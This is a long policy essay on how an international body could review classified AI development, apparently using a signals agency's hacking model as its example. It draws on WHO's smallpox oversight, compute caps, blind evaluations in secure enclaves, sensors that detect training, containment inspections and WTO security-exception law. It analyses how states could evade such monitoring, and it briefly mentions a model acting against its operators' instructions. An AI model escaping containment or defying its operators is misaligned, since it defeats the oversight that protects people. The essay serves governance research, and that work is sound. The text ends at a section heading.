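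In November 2004 the committee recommended that WHO allow the marker gene. According to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, it made at least six other recommendations at the same time and tried to keep the full list private even after someone leaked the first one. WHO's Director-General, Lee Jong-wook, reviewed the proposals himself. A press report reproduced in GMWatch's *Protest against the development of GM smallpox to the World Health Organisation* says he rejected inserting smallpox genes into related viruses. He sent proposals for four other experiments, including genetic modification of smallpox itself, to the Assembly in May 2005. People's Health Movement, which campaigns for the destruction of the virus, says the genetic engineering experiments were "subsequently cancelled".

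The ban was still in place around 2023, when Hutson's presentation listed putting smallpox genes in related viruses as an option with some scientific advantages but marked it "not permitted by WHO". A US government laboratory has gone without a research method for many years because an international body refused it. It gave up fairly little, though, since CDC had other ways to test drugs and vaccines. A signals intelligence agency would give up much more if it were refused its best hacking model.

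The scientific experts were more permissive than WHO's leadership in this case, but not always. *Dangerous Proposal for “Gain of Function” Modification of Smallpox Virus* (2016), a brief by the campaign group Third World Network, reports that the committee rejected three American proposals in 2014–15. One came from Peter Jahrling, a US government biodefence scientist, who wanted to adapt the virus to monkeys for research on vaccines and drugs. By Jahrling's account, WHO objected that eradication had been possible because smallpox infects only people. He still called his plan "a brilliant idea" in a 2016 documentary, but Third World Network does not accuse him of going ahead without permission. The committee's report had not described the rejected proposals, so the public learned about this one from the film.

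### Should the two governments keep the virus?

The security case for keeping the virus is that someone else may have it. In 1992 a senior Soviet defector told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced tons of smallpox as a weapon. Later reports suggested that undeclared samples might exist elsewhere in Russia and in North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Most countries had stopped routine vaccination by the early 1980s, so few young people would have any protection.

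Supporters of this view also say defences must work against the real virus, and that substitutes can mislead. Hutson describes a diagnostic test that detected smallpox DNA but missed the intact virus until CDC changed the procedure. Some antibodies stuck to virus inactivated by radiation but not to live virus. In 2018 most committee members thought scientists still needed live virus to develop drugs. Tecovirimat became the first approved smallpox drug that year, but resistance to it has since appeared in patients with mpox, a related disease.

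The first argument for destruction is the risk of an accident or theft. In 2014 staff at a US government facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live smallpox. If a government can lose track of the virus for decades, its official stock may be less secure than it claims. But the discovery also supports keeping the two official collections, because destroying them would not remove forgotten samples.

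Third World Network argues that the research keeps creating reasons for more research, because each new strain or finding raises another possible threat that scientists then need the virus to study. It adds that an independent group of WHO experts found no public health reason to keep the stocks. In 2018, even a majority of the committee thought that new vaccines no longer required live virus, beyond studies it had already approved, and members were divided over diagnostic tests.

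D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, told Tucker and Okutani that the US government saw the review process as a way to put off destroying the virus indefinitely. The Assembly's repeated postponements are consistent with that, although the mpox outbreaks also gave member states a newer reason to keep postponing. An AI regime could face similar delays if it approved a dangerous model temporarily but let the model's owner decide when the need had ended.

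### What the inspectors check

Since 2007 the Assembly has required WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years and to publish the reports with sensitive details removed. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts usually visit when a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for maintenance, so they can enter areas that are hard to reach when live virus is in use. They examine the building, staff training, emergency plans and security, and grade any problems by urgency.

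The inspectors check whether declared work is safe and secure, but they don't search the rest of the country for hidden virus. Tucker and Okutani criticise the research review for the same limitation, because it covers only the projects that governments declare. A secret weapons programme could continue at another site while both official laboratories passed every inspection.

Inspections have also fallen behind schedule. WHO lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap partly due to COVID-19. Inspectors returned in October 2023 and November 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine. Tucker and Okutani attribute WHO's access to its reputation for political neutrality, which lets its officials enter places that would be closed to representatives of a foreign government. An AI body whose inspectors came from rival intelligence services would not have that advantage.

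### What changed when the United States left WHO

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It had stopped paying WHO and withdrawn its staff. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reported that the government would deal with WHO only as needed to complete the withdrawal. US senators warned in a letter to the administration, released by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), that the withdrawal raised biosafety risks, and cited WHO's role in controlling the smallpox stocks.

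WHO's inspectors nevertheless visited CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026, around the time WHO had planned before the withdrawal. WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked CDC for a plan to follow up on smaller points. The United States therefore allowed at least one inspection after leaving WHO.

The status of the review of American research is less clear. The latest meeting listed on WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* was in November 2024, two months before President Trump announced the withdrawal. No public evidence shows whether CDC still submits its projects or would accept a refusal. The US government now has less reason to worry about the Assembly's disapproval, and as a non-member it will have no vote when the Assembly next reviews the stocks. But it still has an interest in keeping the arrangement, because Russia would find it easier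 to reject international review if the United States had already done so.

### How much of this would work for AI?

WHO's committee has an unusually easy job. It oversees one virus at two known sites, and in 2018 it had only ten projects to assess. Governments are the main customers for smallpox drugs and vaccines, so companies lose little when the committee refuses a project. Frontier models have many developers and users, and a company that is refused a training run could lose its lead over competitors.

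The committee has also never had to judge a request made openly for offensive purposes. American and Russian scientists say they want better tests, drugs and vaccines, and WHO can publish summaries of their work. The signals agency wants its model partly for attack and would keep most of the application secret.

Smallpox researchers have to show that no safer substitute would work, and this rule could transfer fairly well to AI. A reviewer could ask the agency why a weaker model would not be enough to find and repair flaws in its own government's systems. The rule would be much less useful for the offensive part of the application, because there the agency wants the dangerous ability itself.

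Gene synthesis is gradually making control over the physical stocks less effective. WHO's 2019 report says scientists could now recreate smallpox from public information with common laboratory procedures. Researchers had already made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. WHO's rules forbid attempts to produce live smallpox from DNA, and no laboratory except the two official ones may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. WHO relies on each country to enforce these rules in laboratories it does not inspect. Better algorithms could similarly weaken an AI regime that relied on monitoring a few large data centres.

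## Could classified AI work be exempted without hiding the catastrophic risk?

Smallpox researchers tell WHO's committee what they want to do with the virus, but a signals intelligence agency would not describe its operations to a foreign panel. Its government would probably ask for an exemption for classified work. Other countries could more easily accept an exemption that let the agency keep its secrets but still required a review of the catastrophic risk.

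### Where could a treaty draw the line?

A treaty could define exempt work by its purpose, the facility, the model version, or the stage of the model's life cycle.

| Exempt part | What the international body sees | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: military and intelligence work | civilian models, and the state's word about the rest | everything the state calls security work |
| Facility: listed classified data centres | chips, logs and training runs at all other sites | all activity inside the listed sites |
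| Model version: copies adapted for agencies | the general model and its test results | the adapted copy and what it can do |
| Stage: use after training | every large training run, including classified ones | who uses the model, and for what |

A purpose line is the easiest of these for governments to accept and the easiest to stretch. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in modern AI. They write about autonomous weapons and want oversight to depend on how a system behaves rather than what its owners call it. For example, the agency's operators could switch their model from repairing their own government's software to attacking someone else's in an afternoon, without changing a single weight.

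A facility line gives inspectors something physical to check, such as a fence and a list of chips, but it leaves the state free to train models inside the fence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. By that standard, a closed site is tolerable only if it is too small for a forbidden training run. Armed forces may also be unwilling to reveal where their chips are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) suggests research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors would check and fit with monitoring equipment before the military moved them to undisclosed locations.

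Exempting one version of a model would suit companies that already make separate products for government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But as with the EU's exemption, tests of the general model would no longer describe the agency's copy after fine-tuning. A treaty could limit further training of the exempt copy, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does for older models, with a ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Such a ceiling limits only the amount of training, so a short training run on breaking into power grids could stay well below it.

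Reviewing training and exempting later use looks the most promising, because the agency would have to submit even its classified training runs but could then keep its targets and methods secret. However, a model can become more dangerous after training if the agency fine-tunes it again or connects it to better tools. Its weights also remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

### Why the declared purpose doesn't change the danger

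One set of weights can serve the public through a company's website and an agency on a secret network. A thief who stole either copy would get the same abilities. An accident, such as a test that spreads beyond the test network, would do the same damage whether the operators meant to defend or attack. So would a loss of control, in which the model acts against its operators' instructions. None of the four lines separates models by what the weights can do or how well their owner guards them, so none tracks these dangers.

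Secret sites are not always more dangerous. An intelligence agency may have isolated networks, armed guards and vetted staff, while AI companies' security was still weak in 2024, so moving a model from a company to an agency could make theft less likely. But the US government has lost hacking tools before, and an agency whose work is exempt has no outsider to point out its mistakes. The probability of catastrophe, p in the earlier model, could rise or fall when work becomes classified, and other countries could not tell which had happened.

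### How to check computing without reading it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, says inspectors must confirm both that a state uses its declared computing power as it claims and that it has no large amount of undeclared computing power.

Inspectors can check declared computing by accounting for chip-hours. A chip can do only so much work in a day, so a data centre has a fixed number of chip-hours each day. The operator logs what each chip did, and inspectors check the log. The operator then shows that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests checking the log partly by rerunning some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result.

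A repeat run needs the original code and data, which a state will not simply hand over. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, inspect and guard together. It would work as follows:

1. While a job runs in the state's own data centre, hardware there produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them.
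2. The state later sends the encrypted file to the neutral centre.
3. Machines at the centre confirm that the file matches the commitment and test it against the treaty's rules.
4. The centre releases the verdict, and neither side sees the other's data.

The design assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. It is a digital counterpart to managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, since the host answers the inspectors' question without showing them the classified material.

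### Tests that hide the model and the questions

An evaluation could work similarly. The state wants to keep its weights secret, and the international body wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes devices that would reveal only the final result to each side. The devices could also show that a developer had run a given test at regular intervals during training.

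In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues) reported the first live test that kept both a company's model and an outside body's questions secret. The test used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave's chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint, loads its secret material and approves the code before the test begins. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

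The trial is progress, but it was easier than testing an agency's model would be. Staff at AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, read the model's answers and graded them. An agency would not let foreigners read the attack code its model wrote, so software inside the enclave would have to do the grading. The evaluators also could not inspect all of Google's code, and they relied on Google's own services to confirm that the enclave was genuine. Trask and colleagues also explain that an enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. For an American agency's model, both might be American companies.

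The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that today's enclaves are unlikely to be secure against every state. If one were breached, the agency could lose its weights and the inspectors could receive a false result. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors must confirm that the model they test is the one the agency uses, and that the science of evaluation is still young. A particular test may not reveal everything a model can do.

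A pass-or-fail test of hacking skill would do little to help decide the agency's application, because the agency wants a model skilled enough to fail. The test would be more useful when a state asks to exempt a model it describes as harmless. It could also show whether a model the body has already reviewed has since crossed a higher threshold.

### How soon could these methods be ready?

| Method | Position in late 2026 | Expected time |
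|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and visits to declared sites | usable | little or none |
| Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers | usable | little preparation |
| Secret tests in enclaves | first live trial, on one chip | larger clusters are the next step, with no date |
| Recorders on a data centre's cables | designed | a few months for a small team to build a demonstration device |
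| Secure processors added to existing chips | designed | under two years to design and test one version |
| New metering built into chips | no working prototype | several years to reach a meaningful share of chips |
| Neutral data centre and checks on all large computations | proposed | a few years; feasible after five years of serious effort |

The estimate for cable recorders comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). The estimate for added processors comes from Scher and Thiergart, and the longer estimates come from Harack and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the assessment that built-in metering lacks a working prototype, and rates chip registries as feasible in the near term.

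These dates assume that governments want the system and will pay for it. Most come from people who design such systems, who may be optimistic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The RAND paper outlines plausible answers to every problem it identifies, but predicts that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore depend mainly on counting chips, visiting sites and talking to staff.

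### What a cap on classified computing can establish

Suppose the home state declares 100 units of computing capacity. It opens 85 to inspection and keeps 15 classified. Let each unit be 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and let each chip perform 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, which is roughly the rate that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty. The largest training run that the closed part could complete in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) is then

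15,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

All 100 units could complete a run of nearly 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> in the same time, so the cap rules out the largest secret runs. The closed part could still train a model with about six times as much computation as GPT-4, slightly more than the usual regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. It would exceed the threshold for the draft treaty's ban, 10<sup>24</sup>, in under 19 hours.

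The percentage alone doesn't determine how much computation the closed part can do. If a unit were 100 chips instead of 1,000, the closed part would still be 15% of the total, but it would need more than two years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A treaty should therefore limit the number of classified chips rather than their share. Running time also matters, because a site that runs twice as long can use twice as much computation for training.

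Gaps in the inspectors' knowledge add to the state's room for secret work:

| What inspectors know | Units that could feed a secret run | Largest 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| all open computing explained, no hidden chips | 15 | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 5% of open computing unexplained | 19.25 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 5% unexplained, plus 10 hidden units | 29.25 | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Ten hidden units is a realistic worry. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that hold more than about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips but may miss smaller ones. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner but located the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with legal powers and intelligence reports should do better.

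They would need to do much better to meet some proposals. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China confine AI training to audited data centres. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that the plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing. In the example, a state with a proportional share of the uncovered 1% would have about one hidden unit, which would hardly change the result and would matter far less than the 15 classified units.

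### What the cap cannot establish

The cap does almost nothing to prevent fine-tuning. The agency could copy an approved model into the closed part and train it further for attack. The 15 units would complete 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the draft treaty's ceiling for further training, in less than two hours. That is under a thousandth of what they could do in 90 days, so inspectors who knew only the size of the closed part could not tell whether fine-tuning had happened.

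A better training method would also weaken the cap. If researchers found a way to reach the same ability with one-seventh of the computation, the 15 closed units could do what 105 did before. Researchers would not need many chips to look for such methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing than eight H100 chips provide. The closed part of the example has room for 1,875 groups of eight. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger trials to find out which ones help a frontier model.

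If the treaty sets the cap as a percentage, growth in computing capacity is a further problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that capacity doubles every six months. At that rate, a 15% share would match the state's entire original capacity after about 16 months. Gan models a pause between two rivals, one of them six months behind. The weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, but less than 6 if it did so after two years, because it would have more chips by then. That would leave the other country less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, both countries gain enough from the agreement to justify the cost of the necessary monitoring until about month 19. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth its cost even at the start.

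Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast, and does not model classified sites. But a site that inspectors can't enter would presumably make monitoring more expensive, and the result suggests even a modest exemption could make an agreement no longer worthwhile.

Some critics reject the whole approach. NIPP (2026), a US defence policy institute, calls it a category error to treat AI like a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability, with states competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. The example supports part of this objection, since the same 15,000 chips could run a hospital's scheduling system or attack its network. But computing power is the easiest of NIPP's listed inputs for inspectors to count. Counting it can limit the size of a secret project without showing what the project does.

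### Could a secret site run models but not train them?

A treaty could tighten the limit without requiring the state to disclose what the classified site is for. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a user's question requires sending only a little text in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could run a model, but the groups could not efficiently train one together. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the hardware, but not read any code.

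In the example, this would limit the agency to 128 chips for any one run, reducing the largest 90-day run from 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to about 10<sup>24</sup>. A group would need almost 25 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Fine-tuning would remain possible, since a group could complete 10<sup>23</sup> operations in about nine days.

A sensor on the power supply might help to detect that fine-tuning. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the supply of a single AI chip. Kimpson trained a detector on recordings of the chip doing permitted work, either answering questions or sitting idle, so that it would flag anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, including when Kimpson tried to disguise the training. It also caught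 all 188 short bursts of training that interrupted permitted work, typically within three seconds.

This is nearly what a carve-out by stage requires, because the sensor can tell training from use without revealing what the model is doing. But the experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, while the largest models have more than a trillion and run on many chips. The method also depends on a genuine and complete recording of the permitted work. Inspectors would have to supervise that recording at the classified site, and the agency might object to having them there even for a day.

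### Keeping the use secret and inspecting the containment

A different compromise would disclose the site and hide only what the agency does there. The international body would check how the agency guards the weights and whether the model can act outside its permitted machines, and it would receive reports of serious incidents. It would not ask about targets, operations or results. Like paragraph 14 of the nuclear agreements, this would leave the military activity alone, but inspection would continue during it.

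In the earlier model, the international reviewer refused when p was 2% but would have approved below 1%. Suppose the 2% consists of 1.2% from theft, 0.3% from accidents and loss of control, and 0.5% from the agency's own operations. If containment cuts the combined 1.5% from theft, accidents and loss of control by four-fifths, to 0.3%, then adding the 0.5% from operations gives a p of 0.8%, and the reviewer would approve.

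If operations alone carried a risk above 1%, no amount of containment would change the reviewer's decision. The reviewer would also have to estimate that risk without seeing the operations. Inspection matters because a promise to contain the model doesn't lower the risk by itself. With these figures, the reviewer should approve only if it is at least 83% confident that the containment is real. A government's promise might not give a rival that much confidence, but regular inspections could.

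Many of the necessary checks are ordinary. Inspectors could count the copies of the weights, test the locks and alarms, and see who has access. They could also confirm that the site limits how much data leaves it. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte. If only one gigabyte a day could leave the building, copying the weights out would take nearly three years. Scher and Thiergart likewise consider it promising to keep weights inside one data centre and watch that centre closely.

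The recorders designed by Cankaya and colleagues could make the limit easier to enforce. They would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and produce a fingerprint of all the data that passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind a fingerprint and have a protected facility check it for violations. The data would include details of the agency's operations, so the agency would have to trust that facility with its most sensitive secrets. The agency might accept a simple limit on volume much more readily.

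Containment would also limit what the agency could do. A model on an isolated network can find flaws and write attack code for people to use elsewhere, but it can't run a live operation against a foreign computer. To let the model break into networks by itself, the agency would have to connect it to the internet, and inspectors could then no longer call it contained. The attack code is also a danger, since it is far smaller than the weights and can leak after it leaves the building. The duty to report incidents would therefore have to cover lost tools as well as stolen models.

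The compromise is weaker for biology, because the most dangerous product of a biological design model might be a short file that no practical limit on outgoing data would stop. A reviewer would have to rely much more on limits on who could use the model and independent checks of what they took away.

Incident reporting is the part a state could most easily neglect. A government that has lost a dangerous model has strong reasons to hide the loss. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify arrangements for detecting AI emergencies today, and answer only "maybe" on whether they could after five years of serious effort. Whistleblowers could help, but the RAND paper notes that their usefulness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies tell few people and select for loyalty. A treaty could encourage honesty by treating a prompt report more leniently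 than a concealed loss, though this would work only if the state thought others might find out anyway.

Governments may still find this compromise easier to accept than a licence that foreigners could withdraw. The American memorandum of June 2026 required that no outsider be able to disable the government's AI systems without the government's approval. An inspector who could examine the security measures but not switch anything off would not break that rule. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government write guidelines for protecting model weights, test them in a government facility, and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If the test site were unclassified, foreign experts could examine the standard before anyone asked to see it applied at a classified site.

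### The agencies' objection that a test result is itself a secret

Intelligence agencies could object that even a "pass" or "fail" result reveals something to an enemy. Suppose a test checked whether an agency's model could forge a particular kind of digital signature. If the result showed that it could, everyone who relied on that kind of signature would replace it, and the agency would lose the advantage it had built the model to gain. Repeated tests would reveal more, because rivals could follow the agency's progress from one threshold to the next. Inspection visits can also serve as cover for spying, and Friedman points out that each side would have to trust the other not to use them that way.

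The objection is serious, and governments have acted on similar fears. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his regime's security arrangements.

Past arms control suggests that it can help to have inspectors answer a narrow question. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors could tell the two apart with little disruption by using a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads. But Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI has no equivalent, because no physical measurement can show what harm a model might do.

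The best reply is therefore to let the state skip the capability test if it concedes that its model belongs in the most dangerous category and accepts the strictest containment. Inspectors would examine locks, cables and copies of the model, and would learn nothing about which codes or networks it could break. The state could guard some ordinary models in the same way, so that strict protection alone would not reveal where its best one was. The arrangement would still reveal that a major intelligence agency has a powerful hacking model, but this would surprise few people after 2026, when published tests showed commercial models taking over simulated networks that had no active defenders.

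This arrangement protects the agency's secrets, but if the body agrees never to test the model, it can't discover that the model has become more dangerous than the strictest containment was designed to handle. It could reduce that risk by reviewing each new training run and raising the containment standard as public models improve. Even so, a government could build a model that no foreign reviewer would accept under any containment, and the inspectors who checked the containment every month would not know.

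## Which decision should prevail when the two reviewers disagree?

Better containment can make some projects safe enough for both reviewers. In other cases, the home state will still approve the signals agency's training run and the international body will still refuse it. Negotiators could choose from at least five rules for settling the clash:

| Rule | What happens to the agency's run after an international refusal |
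|---|---|
| Either reviewer can refuse | it stops |
| Free override | it goes ahead if the state says so |
| Conditional override | it goes ahead after notice, written reasons and agreed protections |
| Independent panel | it waits for a ruling |
| Rule by hazard | it stops if the model has a capability on a short forbidden list; otherwise the state decides |

### If either reviewer can refuse

A strict two-key rule mainly helps people who would be harmed if the model leaked but wouldn't benefit from its use, such as patients in a third country's hospitals. It also helps the agency's targets, who would want the model refused even if its containment were perfect.

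Time pressure favours whoever wants to refuse. Suppose the agency learns that a hostile state has a model that can break into hospital networks, and it wants its own model to find and repair the same flaws first. The international body could stop the agency's model by postponing a meeting. A deadline would help, but the treaty would also have to specify what happens if the reviewers miss it. If the agency may then proceed, the home state has a reason to send reviewers a huge file as late as it can. If the agency must wait, a rival can block the work by asking questions until the deadline passes.

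A rival could also vote against another state's model while building the same kind itself. Its chance of blocking the model would depend on the voting rule. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA's 35-member Board reserves 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. On an AI board of that size, a single rival could block every application if approval had to be unanimous. If a refusal instead needed two-thirds of all members, the rival would have to persuade 23 others, and the home state could save its project with the support of 11 others. But a state with enough allies could also save a dangerous project this way.

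Another remedy would be to apply each refusal to every member, so that if the body refused the agency's model, no member could train one with the same capability for, say, a year. A rival would then have to give up its own project to block the agency's. The rule would not deter a state that expected to hide its project from inspectors.

### If the state can override freely

Under a free override, the agency gets its model as soon as its government insists. No rule is faster in an emergency, but this one gives a government little reason to wait when there is no emergency. Other countries gain at most a warning, which they could use to strengthen their networks or to press the home state in private. Rivals could not abuse their votes, because the votes would not be binding, but they could cite each override to justify one of their own.

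The right to override a refusal would also help powerful states more than small ones. *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), from the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, argues that a security exception that states judge for themselves would protect only those with enough geopolitical weight to use it. A small state that overrode a refusal might lose its supply of AI chips, but the United States would face much less risk because it helps to control that supply.

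### How trade law treats self-judging exceptions

Governments have argued for decades over a similar override in trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), first agreed in 1947, is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Article XXI, which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) reprint in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action:

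- relates to nuclear material;
- relates to the arms trade or to supplies for a military establishment; or
- comes "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The dispute is over how much of the provision the words "which it considers" cover. If they cover all of it, a state can declare an emergency, call its own measure necessary and leave nothing for anyone to review.

In 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether it could examine a state's security claim. Ukraine had complained that Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing Russian territory directly to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. They had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross at all. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine a security claim, and the United States, which took part as a third party, agreed. Russia did not try to show that its restrictions complied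 with ordinary trade rules.

The panel's report, WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), rejected that argument and divided the decision between the state and the panel:

| Issue | Who decides | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or emergency? | the panel | yes; the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict |
| Did Russia act during it? | the panel | yes |
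| What were Russia's essential security interests? | Russia, in good faith | its vague account was just good enough |
| Could the restrictions plausibly protect them? | the panel, applying a low standard | yes |
| Were the restrictions necessary? | Russia | not reviewed |

Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its argument that nobody could review its claim. The panel counted "heightened tension or crisis" as an emergency, but wanted a fuller explanation from a state whose situation was further from armed conflict. It also considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency. A commentator in *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), on the trade-law site IELP Blog, thought this standard was low enough for the United States to meet in its own pending cases.

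Later panels were stricter. In 2020, a panel considered Qatar's complaint that Saudi Arabia had prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers and had failed to prosecute a channel that pirated its programmes. The panel agreed that there was an emergency, since Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar. It accepted the security defence for the restriction on lawyers because that restriction fitted a policy of ending contact with Qataris. It rejected it for the failure to prosecute because Saudi prosecutors could act against a pirate without dealing with anyone from Qatar.

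The United States lost its cases in December 2022. One panel did not find an emergency that could justify American tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium (WTO, 2022). Another case concerned an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China". In *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, Chaisse and Olaoye (2023) explain that the panel in this case found no emergency partly because the United States had not broken off relations with either Hong Kong or China. They think the ruling set a high threshold.

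Chaisse and Olaoye report that the United States rejected all five recent rulings on security exceptions. In January 2023 it appealed against the steel and Hong Kong rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. According to IELP Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the United States also planned to seek an official interpretation that would leave judgements about security exceptions to each state.

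The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposed such an interpretation. Each member would decide for itself whether there was an emergency and whether its action was necessary, and a panel could only note that the member had invoked the exception. The paper calls litigation over essential security "futile" because a ruling will not change a government's view of what its security requires. The American trade office, USTR, published the paper on 23 March, just before a conference of trade ministers in Cameroon. The conference finalised no mandate for reform, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *14th WTO Ministerial Conference*.

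### Could good-faith review work for AI?

If an AI treaty copied Article XXI and the agency's government invoked it after a refusal, the government might not need to show an emergency. The article separately covers supplies for a military establishment, and some signals agencies, such as the NSA, belong to one. If the government did need to show an emergency, the result would be hard to predict, because tension between large rivals is common but the Hong Kong panel looked for something closer to a breakdown in relations. The government could easily meet the other requirements by saying that it wanted to protect its networks from foreign attack, since a model that finds software flaws could plausibly help.

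The agency would probably pass, even though its model might still be dangerous. Good faith concerns a government's motives, which don't affect how easily it could lose the model's weights. The Russian ruling also lets the state decide whether its action is necessary, and has no step for weighing the harm to others. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024) make a related criticism in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, that the trade panels concentrate on when a state may act rather than on what it does.

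Evidence would be another difficulty. Russia described the emergency only as a "hypothetical question" to avoid disclosing information, and the panel relied on public UN resolutions and sanctions. A secret training run would leave no comparable public record.

Good-faith review could still catch pretexts, as it did in the Saudi case. A government would probably fail this review if it cited network defence to justify a model for designing viruses or a commercial product that the international body had refused. For the agency's model, reviewers would also have to ask whether the state had done everything it reasonably could to protect other countries from a leak or an accident. Inspectors could partly check this by examining the containment.

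### If the state can override only with notice, reasons and conditions

A conditional override would let a state proceed after a refusal if it met conditions meant to address the risk. The government would have to notify the international body, explain to a small group of cleared reviewers why it needed the model, and accept inspections of how it guards the weights. The agency would still get its model, and other countries would get a warning and some assurance about containment, but they could not stop the training run.

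The treaty could also give states a remedy when an override harms them. The Biden administration suggested a version of this for trade in December 2024. As IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) explains, each state would have judged its own security needs, but a country that lost trade as a result could have brought a "non-violation" claim. Such a claim seeks to restore the balance of trade benefits without alleging that anyone broke the rules. The security section of the 2026 American paper does not mention this remedy.

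For AI, the price could be liability for damage abroad. In the earlier example, the state bore 20% of the world's loss and approved the run. If it also had to pay for half of the damage elsewhere, its share would rise to 60% and its expected loss from 4 to 12, which is more than its gain of 10. It would then drop the project voluntarily. This would work only if the state believed it would have to pay, and after a catastrophe it might not be able to.

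Urgent cases would be easier to handle than under a strict two-key rule, because inspectors could review the full containment plan during the months that training takes. The state could start the run on the day it gave notice, but it could not use the finished model until inspectors had accepted the plan. Basic security would have to be in place from the first day, since a thief could copy a partly trained model.

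Both sides could abuse the rule. A government could send the same paragraph about national security every time, and a rival could use the notices to learn which capabilities the agency wanted and when it expected to have them. Some governments might not send notices at all. The American paper on WTO reform reports that 113 members, more than two-thirds, had not submitted their 2025 subsidy notifications by the responsible committee's last meeting that year. Subsidies are far less sensitive than intelligence work. The paper proposes that members treat unreported measures worse than reported ones. An AI treaty could similarly remove the right to override from any state that had used it secretly.

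### If an independent panel decides

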